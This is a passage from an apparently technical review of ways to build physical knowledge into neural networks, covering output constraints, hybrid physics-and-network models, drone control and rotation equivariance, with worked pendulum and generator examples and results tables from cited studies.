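| Target | Shape given to the SPN | SPN | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | increasing | 3.0 | 44.6 |
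| log(x + 1) | increasing, flattening | 3.3 | 40.2 |
| −e^(−(x+y)) | increasing, flattening, sign of the interaction | 12.7 | 23.7 |
| x^0.3·y^0.7 | increasing, flattening | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| 0.1(x² + y²) | convex, no interaction | 53.4 | 78.7 |

The SPN did better every time, but on the last target its error was still over 20 times its error inside the training range. Outside that range, convexity gives the prediction a lower bound but no upper bound.

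A second test used about 690,000 measurements from the cooling plant of the Marconi100 supercomputer. Power use should rise with both outside temperature and computing load, and the SPN was constrained to follow both rules. The ordinary network broke the temperature rule in 14% of the slices checked and the load rule in 21%, but its test error was slightly lower, at 1,209 against the SPN's 1,247. Suau and colleagues attribute this difference to a four-hour chiller shutdown, which the ordinary network fitted and the SPN could not. If the aim is to predict normal operation, fitting the shutdown is a fault. The test data came from the same period as the training data, so the result provides little evidence about extrapolation.

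The largest practical gain came on a simulated pendulum. A planner that used the SPN to predict the pendulum's motion scored −403.1, almost the same as a planner with the true equations (−402.8), while one with an ordinary network scored −682.5. Besides shape constraints, the SPN also encoded that gravity and the motor act independently, that gravity's effect is symmetric, and where that effect vanishes. The comparison does not show how much each of these contributed to the gain.

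### Correcting the output

Another approach lets the network predict freely and then moves the prediction to an allowed value. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, do this for affine constraints, which place lower and upper limits on weighted sums of the outputs. If f is the raw output and the constraints are bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ, the final output is

P = f + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − Af) − ReLU(Af − bᵘ)],

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix A and both limits can depend on the input.

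For the two generators, A = (1, 1) and both limits are 10. If the raw outputs are 7 and 5, then Af = 12. The first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives 2. Since AAᵀ = 2, both entries of A⁺ are ½, and the correction subtracts 1 from each output. The result is 6 and 4, the nearest pair that adds up to 10.

With several constraints, HardNet does not always choose the nearest allowed point. Suppose the first generator also has a maximum of 8 megawatts. Its raw output of 7 is already within this limit, and HardNet does not change any weighted sum that is within its limits. It therefore takes the whole surplus from the second generator and returns 7 and 3, so adding the maximum changes the answer even though the raw output did not exceed it.

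Min and Azizan prove that this layer preserves universal approximation: a large enough network with the layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function that obeys the constraints on a bounded region. This holds because a raw output close to an allowed target violates the constraints only slightly, so the correction is small. The proof assumes that every input has at least one allowed output, and that A varies continuously with the input and has linearly independent rows. The condition on the rows means there can be at most as many two-sided constraints as outputs.

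Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *CAffNet* that HardNet's result can violate the constraints when the rows are dependent. Their layer tries the constraints in small groups and keeps the closest candidate that satisfies every constraint. It handles any number of constraints and preserves universal approximation, but the number of groups can grow quickly. With twenty constraints, there are 210 groups for two outputs and more than a million for twenty outputs.

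Projection can also obstruct training, much as clipping does. Suppose the generators may supply at most 10 megawatts in total and the correct outputs are 4 and 4. Projection turns raw outputs of 7 and 5 into 6 and 4. Raising or lowering both raw outputs by the same small amount doesn't change the result, so the gradient can only bring them closer together. If the network were trained on this example alone, its projected outputs would stop at 5 and 5. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes a layer that avoids this by shrinking every set of raw outputs towards a point inside the allowed region, so that different raw outputs always give different results. The layer also preserves universal approximation, but it never reaches the boundary, which is a disadvantage when the best decision lies there.

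Min and Azizan compared HardNet with an ordinary network, a network trained with a penalty for violating constraints, and DC3, which reduces violations through repeated small corrections. One task was to learn a curve on the interval from −2 to 2 from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, given regions that the curve had to avoid. Another was to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles while keeping an objective function low.

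| Method | Curve: error | Curve: largest violation | Vehicle: cost | Vehicle: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 422 | 158 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 519 | 0 |

On the curve, the forbidden regions extended beyond the data, so they gave HardNet information about the curve there, while the penalty applied only to the sampled points. A designer who knew the regions could also have penalised violations between 1.2 and 2, which would have made the test fairer. For the vehicle, HardNet had no violations, and its cost was about 8% higher than the penalty method's. A conventional safe controller also had no violations, but its cost was 948.

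A third task was to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet satisfied all the constraints and came within 1.3% of a standard solver's result, taking 6.7 milliseconds compared with the solver's 1,182. The penalised network took only 0.4 milliseconds but slightly violated all 50 equations. HardNet took 17 times as long to train as the penalised network.

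### Mixing the corners of the allowed region

*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, 2021) describes ConstraintNet, which can only produce allowed outputs, so they need no correction. The designer supplies the corners of the allowed region, and the network outputs an average of the corners using softmax weights. For example, if two generators must produce a total of 10 and neither can have a negative output, the corners are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give outputs of 6 and 4. The corners can differ for each input. Softmax weights are never exactly 0 or 1, so the output can approach the edge of the region but not reach it.

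On a task of locating eyes and noses in photographs, ConstraintNet processed the test set in 33.2 seconds, almost the same time as an unconstrained network, while a general-purpose projection layer took 64.8 seconds. When the allowed region was a triangle, ConstraintNet took 34.2 seconds and the projection layer took 295.5. ConstraintNet was also more accurate than the unconstrained network, but it had extra information because its allowed regions always contained the correct answer.

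### Error bounds beyond the training data

A bound on the error would be more useful than any of these constraints. In *BEACONS*, Gorard, Hakim and Juno (2026) seek one for hyperbolic equations, which describe waves and flows. Mathematicians can trace the solution of such an equation at any later time back to the starting conditions, and so work out how smooth it will be long after the training data end. Smooth functions are easier for networks to approximate. If the solution has n continuous derivatives in d dimensions (counting time), some network with one hidden layer of N units has a worst-case error proportional to N^(−n/d), so when n = d = 2, doubling the units halves the error.

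The theorem assumes that the equation is known and has no source term, and that the starting conditions, the flux (the rate at which the quantity flows) and the activation function are all smooth. It proves that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it, and it does not give the constant in front of N^(−n/d). Once a shock (a sudden jump in the solution) forms, adding units to a single network is no longer guaranteed to reduce its error.

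BEACONS tries to control jumps by splitting the solution into a jagged function g followed by a gentle function f, each with its own network. If the networks' errors are e_g and e_f and f has Lipschitz constant L, the total error is at most e_f + L·e_g. Making f gentler reduces L but enlarges the jump in g, so the split has to be chosen carefully.

In one test, a step of height 1 moved at constant speed, and the networks trained on the first third of the simulation and predicted the rest. The software's proven error bounds were 0.904 for a six-layer BEACONS network and 0.707 for an eight-layer one, and the largest observed errors were 0.782 and 0.633. These bounds are very weak, since a network that predicted 0.5 everywhere would never be wrong by more than 0.5. The experimental comparison with ordinary networks of the same size is better evidence. Averaged over the simulation, the BEACONS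 networks' errors were roughly a third as large with six layers and a quarter as large with eight, and their step moved at nearly the right speed.

### Exact conservation in a warmer climate

The main objection to hard constraints is that a network can satisfy them perfectly and still be badly wrong. The strongest evidence comes from Beucler and colleagues, who trained three versions of a convection network on 42 million samples from one simulated climate: one without constraints, one with a conservation penalty, and one that conserved energy and mass to within rounding error. In the tropics of a climate 4 K warmer, all three made extremely large errors, such as overestimating by a factor of five how much convection moistened the air.

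The conservation laws in this problem are four linear equations for 218 outputs, so the prediction can still be wrong in 214 independent directions without violating any of them. For example, too much moistening at one height can offset too much drying at another. The improvement came from the switch to relative humidity described earlier.

Enforcing a true constraint may remove little of the error, as the generator example shows. Suppose the correct outputs are 2 and 8 and the raw prediction is 7 and 5, which has a squared error of 25 + 9 = 34. Moving it to the nearest pair that adds up to 10 gives 6 and 4, with a squared error of 32. This removes the 2 units of error that came from the wrong total but leaves the 32 that came from the wrong split. With the extra limit, HardNet's answer is 7 and 3, which has a squared error of 50, so the correction made the prediction worse even though the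 correct answer obeys both constraints. Projection to the nearest point of a convex region cannot increase the error when the correct answer is in that region, because it never moves a prediction farther from any allowed answer.

### Stability, data and safety limits

Advocates can accept all this and still want the constraint, because accuracy in unfamiliar conditions is only one reason for having it. If a climate model calls a network every half hour and each call loses a millionth of the atmosphere's water, 1.7% is gone after a year and 83% after a century. Beucler and colleagues say that climate models require conservation to within rounding error, which no penalty can guarantee. The same argument applies to river models such as the mass-conserving LSTM, which accounts exactly for its water. Conservation alone does not make a simulation stable, since a model can keep the total right while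 the amounts at different heights drift.

Constraints can also make up for missing data. In Suau and colleagues' sigmoid test, the SPN's error outside the training range varied much less between training runs than the ordinary network's, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 51.7 respectively. Requiring the curve to rise removed most of the variation that the training data allowed. But these tests kept the number of training examples fixed, so they do not show how much data a constraint saves.

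The argument is most convincing for safety limits, which are meant to exclude dangerous outputs rather than find the best one. Brosowsky and colleagues trained networks to control a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, with an acceleration limit recalculated at each moment. After a million training steps, the unconstrained network crashed in 0.7% of simulated drives, while ConstraintNet, which had the limit built in, never crashed. Clipping the unconstrained network's output to the same limits also prevented every crash, but its error in keeping the set distance was more than four times ConstraintNet's, and the ride was less comfortable. ConstraintNet guarantees only that the acceleration stays within the limit. That limit came from a prediction of how the vehicle ahead would move, and a car that cut in too closely could still cause a collision.

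## The case for keeping a known model and learning only what it lacks

A constraint rules out some wrong answers, but the network still has to find the right one, even when the designer could write down most of it. For a swinging pendulum, an equation gives the effect of gravity at every angle, while friction depends on the bearing and the air and is hard to work out. Advocates of hybrid models would use the equation for gravity and train a network only on the friction. The equation is equally valid outside the training range, so only the learned part has to extrapolate.

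Take a pendulum with a light, rigid arm 9.8 metres long, for which gravity contributes an angular acceleration of −sin θ at angle θ. Suppose friction slows it by 0.2 times its angular speed v. In radians and seconds, the full equation is

dv/dt = −sin θ − 0.2v.

The training data cover angles up to 60° on either side and speeds up to 1. The test is a swing that starts almost upright and reaches a speed of 1.5.

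### Three ways to combine a network with an equation

Let F(x; p) be the known equation for how a state x changes, with physical parameters p, and let N be a network. The simplest hybrid adds a correction:

dx/dt = F(x; p) + N(x).

For the pendulum this is dv/dt = −sin θ + N(θ, v), and N should learn −0.2v.

A network can instead supply the known model's parameters:

dx/dt = F(x; N(c)),

where c describes the particular system. For the pendulum, F would be −sin θ − kv, and the network would estimate k from, say, the size of the weight and the type of bearing. This requires knowing that friction is proportional to speed. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, trace this form to the early 1990s. Some flood models use it, with a network setting the coefficients of a water balance.

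The network can also sit inside the numerical solver that turns an equation into a forecast:

xₖ₊₁ = S(xₖ, N(xₖ)),

where S is one time step. Training compares the whole simulated path with the measured one. NeuralGCM, a model of the atmosphere, has this form. The simplest solver for the pendulum moves forward in steps of h seconds:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + h·vₖ
vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + h·(−sin θₖ + N(θₖ, vₖ)).

Here N learns both the friction and the solver's error. This solver adds a little energy at every step, so for small swings and h = 0.1 the network has to learn a friction coefficient of about 0.30 to reproduce the true decay. If the same model were later run with much shorter steps, the pendulum would come to rest too soon. Yin and colleagues saw a mild case of a correction compensating for solver error. When they added a correction to a wave equation that was already exactly right, the logarithm of the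 mean squared error fell from −4.66 to −5.24. They attribute such gains to the difference between the solver that generated the data and the one in the model.

### What happens on the larger swing

A network that had to learn the whole acceleration would do badly on the test swing because it would have to extrapolate sin θ from 60° to 180°. Near the top, gravity's contribution is close to zero, but a tanh network that levels off at the edge of its data would predict 0.87, and a ReLU network that continues its last slope would predict 1.91. In a hybrid model, the known equation gives the gravity term exactly.

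The friction, however, comes from an added correction, which still extrapolates as a network does. The table gives the friction at a speed of 1.5 for the case above and for air drag of 0.2v². The last column is for a model that assumes friction is proportional to speed and learns only the coefficient.

| Friction | Correct value | Correction, ReLU | Correction, tanh | Learned coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
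| 0.2v | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.2v² | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Learning only a coefficient is safest when the assumed form is right. If that form is wrong, the model cannot fit the training data, and here it does worse than the ReLU correction. But the errors in both rows are small compared with getting gravity wrong by 0.87 or 1.91, which is the main argument for hybrid models.

### Why the split between the parts is not unique

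So far the gravity term has been fully known. Suppose instead that nobody has measured the arm, so the model is −a·sin θ + N(θ, v) and training has to find a. The correct value is 1. But any other value fits the data equally well if the network learns

N(θ, v) = (a − 1)·sin θ − 0.2v.

With a = 0.7, for example, the network supplies the missing 30% of gravity. This substitution is undetectable inside the training range. Near the top of the test swing, the equation's share correctly vanishes, but the network's share stays at 0.26 with tanh units or grows to 0.57 with ReLU. At a = 0, the network supplies all of gravity.

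The parameter also loses its meaning. An engineer who calculated the arm's length from a = 0.7 would get 14 metres instead of 9.8.

Leaving out the network does not solve this, because the equation alone must then account for the friction. When Yin and colleagues fitted a frictionless equation to a pendulum with friction, the estimated period was off by 13.2%.

A designer can sometimes remove the ambiguity by restricting the inputs to the network N. If N receives only the speed, it cannot reproduce a force that depends on the angle. This works only if the friction doesn't depend on the angle.

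### The smallest possible correction

APHYNITY, the method of Yin and colleagues, chooses the split that makes the correction as small as possible:

minimise ‖N‖ subject to F + N reproducing the training data,

where ‖N‖ is the root-mean-square size of the correction over the states in those data. In practice, training minimises ‖N‖ plus λ times the error in the simulated paths, and gradually raises λ.

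The pendulum models with different values of a form a straight line in the space of possible equations. The true equation is a point off that line, and the correction is the difference between that point and the model chosen in training. Only one model on the line is nearest to the true equation. Yin and colleagues prove that the split between model and correction is unique whenever every point has exactly one nearest model in the permitted set, which is true of any closed convex set under this measure of size.

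They tested the method on 25 simulated swings with noise. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Log of mean squared error | Error in physical parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | −2.84 | – |
| Frictionless equation alone | −0.14 | 13.2% |
| … with an unrestricted correction | −7.02 | 4.5% |
| … with the smallest correction | −7.86 | 4.0% |
| Full equation alone | −8.28 | 0.45% |
| … with an unrestricted correction | −7.60 | 4.65% |
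| … with the smallest correction | −8.31 | 0.39% |

Most of the gain over the frictionless equation comes from having a correction at all. All the test swings had the same period and friction as the training swings, so the table is mainly evidence about learning from few examples. Keeping the correction small matters most when the equation is already complete, because an unrestricted network then interferes with parameters that fitting the equation alone would have recovered. On a chemical reaction-diffusion problem with the full equation, the parameter error was 25.4% with an unrestricted correction and 0.1% with the smallest one.

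The split between the known model and the learned correction can be unique and still wrong. As a swing dies down, friction pushes the pendulum away from the centre slightly more than towards it, so friction slightly resembles weaker gravity. Choosing the smallest correction therefore attributes some of the friction to the gravity term in the known equation. For small swings of the example pendulum, followed until they stop, this gives a = 0.96 instead of 1. The smallest correction recovers the correct coefficient exactly only if angle and speed are uncorrelated in the data. Yin and colleagues conclude that it does so for a much more heavily damped pendulum, whose correct coefficient is 2, but along the swing they use, the correction is smallest at −0.67, which would mean that gravity pushes the pendulum upwards. The bias may also account for part of the 4.0% error in the table. It is slight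 when the missing effect is small or unlike the known one, and serious otherwise.

### Training on simulated cases outside the data

In *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) found a different weakness in a hybrid model meant to work for many pendulums. An encoder network estimated each pendulum's natural frequency and friction from the first five seconds of its swing, and a gravity equation with an APHYNITY correction then forecast the motion up to 20 seconds. They trained the model on 1,000 simulated pendulums with natural frequencies from 1.5 to 3.1 radians per second and tested it on slower ones, from 0.5 to 1.5. The mean squared error was about six times as large as on pendulums in the training range. The gravity equation was still correct, but the encoder estimated the frequencies poorly because it had not been trained on pendulums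 that slow.

Their remedy, expert augmentation, uses the hybrid model to make its own training data:

1. Train the hybrid model as usual, then freeze the correction.
2. Choose a wider range for the physical parameter, here 0.5 to 3.5.
3. Simulate pendulums across that range with the equation and the frozen correction.
4. Retrain the encoder on the real and simulated swings together, using the known frequencies of the simulated ones as labels.

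The slow pendulums are then inside the encoder's training range. The error on them fell about 11-fold, to roughly the level for familiar pendulums. A second hybrid design improved almost as much. But on an electrical circuit, one design improved only slightly and the other not at all, probably because the measurements did not determine the circuit's parameters well.

The method also worked on videos of a real double pendulum, a chaotic system with one arm hanging from another. Wehenkel and colleagues trained on the slow final 16 seconds of each recording and tested on the fast first 12. The augmented APHYNITY model beat the frictionless equation, a network alone and the same hybrid model without augmentation, although each forecast covered only a fifth of a second. The researchers had chosen the range of simulated speeds after looking at the distribution of speeds in all the recordings, including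 the test portions, so the test conditions were not entirely unknown.

Augmentation lets the encoder handle a wider range of conditions, but it does not extend the range of the learned correction. The simulated pendulums have only the kind of friction the network has learned, so the simulations are wrong if friction behaves differently in the new conditions. Wehenkel and colleagues still saw gains when friction was moderately stronger than in training, but the gains shrank as the difference grew. They also warn that sampling becomes impractical with many physical parameters, and that sampling too wide a range can make the model worse on familiar cases.

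### Constraining the response of the whole model

Both remedies keep a separate equation and correction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, use a single network and put the known formula in the training penalty. The partial dependence of a model on an input is its average prediction when that input has a given value and the other inputs take their values from the data. For the pendulum it is the average predicted acceleration at each angle, which should follow −a·sin θ plus a constant. Training minimises

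(1 − λ)·(prediction error) + λ·(average squared gap between the partial dependence and the formula),

and can learn a and the constant along the way. This is a soft constraint, and it applies only to an average, so individual predictions can still be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The penalty needs no measured outputs at the angles where it applies, so the designer can impose it well beyond the training range. In the pendulum test, the training swings started within 135° of the lowest point. Inside that range, an ordinary network trained on 50 swings matched the constrained ones. With fewer swings, the constraint helped, and a constrained network trained on ten swings did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 25. For swings that started above 135°, the constrained network was clearly better if the penalty covered the full range of angles. Applying the penalty only at angles in the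 training data did not really improve accuracy on either side of 135°.

Measurements of concrete gave a similar result. Claes and colleagues assumed that strength rises with the logarithm of age and penalized networks for departing from that relationship. They trained the networks on samples up to 15 days old and tested them on 706 older ones. When the penalty applied at all ages, the errors were close to those of networks trained on concrete of every age. When it applied only at the training ages, the network ended up no better than an unconstrained one, and sometimes worse.

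APHYNITY also did about as badly as an unconstrained network on the older concrete, even though its equation contained the logarithm. Its correction also takes age as an input, and beyond 15 days the sum of the equation and the correction no longer looked logarithmic. An earlier method from the same group, which fixes the formula before it trains the correction, did much better.

On an artificial problem where the known part was one term in a sum, the hybrid models did best inside the training range, and with 150 or more examples they also did well outside it. With 50 examples, APHYNITY lost much of its advantage, which Claes and colleagues suggest is because the network was compensating for a poorly fitted formula. The hybrid models add the known part to a learned one, which didn't match another problem where the known part multiplied an unknown one. On that problem, they were barely better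 than an ordinary network inside the training range, and the constrained network did far better outside it.

### Tests in process engineering

Engineers often have a rough physical model and very little data. *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) uses data from seven batches in a tank that evaporates water from citric acid until crystals form. In its physical model, the evaporation rate is proportional to the difference between the water's vapour pressure and the tank pressure, and the heat supply is proportional to the difference between the steam and liquid temperatures.

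Each of the seven batches was held out in turn, and every model was tuned on the other six. The losses below combine the errors in temperature and mass. They are given in hundredths, with the standard deviation across batches.

| Model | Training loss | Loss on held-out batches |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Physical model × learned linear factor | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Physical model × network | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
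| Network in place of the physical terms | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |
| Physical model with learned sub-relations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |

The network without physical terms fitted the training batches best but ranked third on the held-out ones. Its results varied the most from batch to batch, and its average plus one standard deviation was worse than the physical model's. The linear factor did best on the held-out batches. With only seven batches, its lead over the network factor is much smaller than the spread between batches, so the evidence for preferring a linear correction is weaker than the evidence for having a correction at all.

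The worst model kept the overall structure but replaced two physical relations, including the one between temperature and vapour pressure, with fitted polynomials. It fitted the training batches better than the physical model, but its loss on new batches was four times as large. Vapour pressure rises steeply with temperature, and small errors in the polynomial grow quickly outside the range of the data. When Villumsen and colleagues learned only the heat supply, a linear factor worked about as well as a neural network. The position of the learned part therefore mattered more here than its flexibility. The linear hybrid model gave a modest practical improvement, predicting the start of crystallisation with a typical error of 6.7 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the physical model.

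Nazemzadeh, Loyola-Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid modelling of heat transfer systems*, had far more data, with 5,708 measurements of vapour condensing in a finned tube. They combined a physical model and a learned one both in parallel, as with an added correction, and in series, where one model feeds the other. Within the range of the data, the hybrid models were about 60% more accurate than the physical model and 25% more accurate than the learned one. In extrapolation, they were 27% and 50% more accurate, respectively. If these percentages are reductions in error, the learned model's error was about half the physical model's within the range of the data and about one and a half times the physical model's in extrapolation. The data are confidential, so the result is hard to check.

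### Drones near the ground and in wind

A drone that hovers just above the ground gets extra lift from the air its rotors push down, and standard flight equations leave this out. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, kept the standard equations and trained a ReLU network to predict the missing force from 350 seconds of piloted flight. Their controller then adjusted the thrust to cancel the predicted force. The error in height on landing fell from 13 cm to zero, and on a path that crossed the edge of a table it fell from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm.

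Shi and colleagues also limited the network's Lipschitz constant L. The missing force depends on the motor commands, and the commands depend on the predicted force, so the controller has to calculate each from the other repeatedly. A small L makes this calculation settle. It also allows a proof that the drone's position error eventually shrinks to at most

ε/(λ(k − Lρ)),

where k and λ are settings of the controller, ρ limits how fast the commands change, and ε is the largest error in the predicted force. The limit on L keeps the bottom of the fraction positive but does nothing to make ε small. The proof assumes that ε is bounded over all the conditions in which the drone flies, and flight data cannot establish that for conditions they do not include.

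The training flights had vertical speeds of up to 1 metre per second. For descents at up to 2 metres per second, the limited network's predictions were much smoother than an unlimited network's. Shi and colleagues call this generalisation, but they did not compare the predictions with measured forces at those speeds. The practical case for the limit is stronger, because without it the controller could issue unexpected commands that led to a crash.

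Later work relies more on new data than on extrapolation. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a Lipschitz-limited network on 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions. The network outputs basic patterns of force, and the controller adjusts how much of each pattern to use while the drone flies. In winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the average tracking error was 66% lower than with a conventional nonlinear controller and 35% to 42% lower than with two adaptive ones. The method also worked in winds that were not in the training data, but the drone was measuring those new conditions as it flew, so only the patterns had to generalize.

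Recent drone controllers vary this method. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) replaces the strict Lipschitz limit with a penalty, and *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) trains the correction during flight. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) restricts the correction to a physically motivated form. Its controller tracked paths as well as one with an unrestricted correction and used a twentieth of the computation. In *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026), a bounded correction cut the error in steady wind by about 49% both inside and outside the training range. That result comes only from simulation, with a single test point outside the range.

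### When a wrong equation does more harm than none

A wrong equation alone can be worse than no equation. In the pendulum test by Yin and colleagues, the frictionless equation had a far larger error than a network with no physics. Adding a learned correction reversed this, because a flexible network can fix almost any mistake in the equation within the training range.

The learned correction may not work outside the training range. Suppose the designer of the example pendulum uses the textbook approximation −θ in place of −sin θ. At 60° the two differ by 0.18, and the correction learns to add this difference. Near the top, the equation gives −3.14, but the correct value is almost zero. A tanh correction still adds only about 0.18, so the hybrid model predicts −2.96, while a tanh network without the equation would have predicted −0.87. With ReLU units, both versions predict −1.91, because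 the network already continues in a straight line outside the training range and adding a linear equation doesn't change that line.

A known equation helps a network that levels off beyond the training data if the gap between the equation and the truth changes less there than the truth does. It helps a ReLU network if that gap stays closer to a straight line than the truth does. The correct gravity term easily meets both conditions, because it leaves only friction to learn. The approximation −θ fits the training data well but falls far short of the first condition.

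An equation can help even if it is not exactly right. Claes and colleagues repeated the concrete test with a square root of age instead of a logarithm. At ages covered by the training data, the square root did no better than using no formula, but on older concrete it did almost as well as the logarithm and much better than an unconstrained network. Both curves rise more slowly with age, and they stay fairly close over moderate ages. If both match the strength gained between day 1 and day 15, the total gain by day 28 is 1.2 times that amount with the logarithm and 1.5 times with the square root. By day 365 the curves are much further apart, at 2.2 and 6.3 times.

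## The case for learning the structure from data

The square root of age worked on older concrete because Claes and colleagues already knew roughly how concrete hardens. All the designs described so far need some such knowledge. The opposing view is that built-in knowledge helps while data are scarce but later limits what a larger network can learn, and that with broad enough training data, most supposedly new cases will resemble ones the network has already seen.

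*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases the argument on 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a general method that used far more computation eventually did better. In chess, a program using deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

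Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it perform best over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Built-in knowledge does not have to stop a method from benefiting from more computation, but Sutton thinks it tends to complicate the method so that extra computation helps less.

An inexact assumption also limits how low the error can go. Suppose that with n training examples, a network with a slightly wrong built-in rule has an error of 1 + 10/√n, and a network without the rule has an error of 40/√n. With 100 examples the errors are 2 and 4, so the rule helps. With 10,000 examples they are 1.1 and 0.4, because more data doesn't reduce the constant error of 1 that the rule causes.

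Much of the knowledge in Sutton's examples was inexact in this way, unlike physical symmetries. A molecule obeys the same laws whichever way it faces, so building in that symmetry adds no error. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes a reply to Sutton, known as the "Bittersweet Lesson", which treats symmetries and conservation laws as truths about the world rather than rules of thumb. Sutton's essay is not entirely consistent on this point. It lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, but also observes that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are built-in symmetries.

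Symmetry is therefore a hard test for Sutton's view. If networks can learn even an exactly true assumption from data without any disadvantage, there is little reason to build it in.

### How a network can respect rotations

Suppose one atom is at the origin and pulls on another at (1, 0) with a force of (−2, 0). If we turn the pair a quarter turn anticlockwise, the second atom moves to (0, 1) and the force on it becomes (0, −2). A network that predicts forces should reproduce this for every molecule and every rotation. In general, a function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

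f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in the set and every input x. The energy of the pair does not change when it turns, and this special case is called invariance.

A layer can guarantee equivariance by using positions only in certain ways. A simple example computes, for each atom i,

vᵢ = Σⱼ φ(rᵢⱼ)·(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the atom's position, rᵢⱼ is its distance from atom j, and φ is an ordinary network with one input. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so φ gives the same numbers as before, while each difference xᵢ − xⱼ rotates. The sum therefore rotates too, whatever the weights of φ. For the pair of atoms, φ(1) = −2 gives the right force in both positions.

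The activation function also has to be equivariant to rotations. ReLU turns the vector (−2, 0) into (0, 0), but after a half turn the same vector is (2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. An equivariant layer can instead multiply the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length.

More accurate designs also use tensors, which can describe finer directional patterns than a single arrow can, but combining tensors takes a lot of computation. According to *EquiformerV3* (2026), this limited how fine the patterns could be in the first Equiformer, an equivariant transformer, until its successor adopted a method that needs less computation.

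### Training on rotated copies

The alternative is data augmentation. The designer keeps an ordinary network and rotates each training molecule at random, along with its forces. After training, the designer can also average the predictions over n rotations g₁ to gₙ:

(1/n)·Σₖ gₖ⁻¹·f(gₖ·x).

This average is exactly equivariant for the four quarter turns in a plane. Averaging over a finite grid reduces the error for all rotations in space but doesn't eliminate it, and each prediction takes n runs of the network.

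*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry, assuming that the copies have to be about 0.1 ångström apart.

| Symmetry | Copies |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift of a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
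| Reordering of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 10³² |

Modern models of atoms almost always have the last two built in, so the dispute is mainly about rotations. The figure of 20,000 looks too low, however, because it counts only the directions in which an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie. The structure can also turn about each of those directions, and including these turns gives about 5 million copies. That is more than the number for shifts, which Bigi and colleagues consider impractical. Networks must therefore need far fewer copies than this count suggests, probably because they interpolate between orientations and because large datasets contain similar groups of atoms facing many ways.

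Direct measurements are more convincing. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer on randomly rotated molecules. They then compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with those it predicted for the original, rotated the same way. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°.

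AlphaFold is the most prominent system to have dropped built-in handling of rotations. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures using a separate frame of reference for each amino acid. AlphaFold 3 predicts raw atom coordinates with no equivariant processing, and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that removing most of AlphaFold 2's frame-based machinery had only a modest effect on accuracy, and that keeping it would have made other kinds of molecule harder to handle.

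AlphaFold 3 is more accurate than its predecessor, but too much else changed for the comparison to show whether built-in symmetry helps. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites the switch away from it as an example of a wider trend and calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons. AlphaFold 3's known faults don't show this either. In one benchmark, 4.4% of its predictions violated chirality, the property that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image, and it sometimes places atoms on top of one another. A rotation-equivariant network could make both mistakes. AlphaFold 3 also tended to predict orderly structure in parts of proteins that have none. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding to the training data predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 that has more built-in structure than AlphaFold 3.

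### Accuracy with the same data

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They then trained a standard transformer and a transformer equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections to predict the next snapshot of a scene from the previous two.

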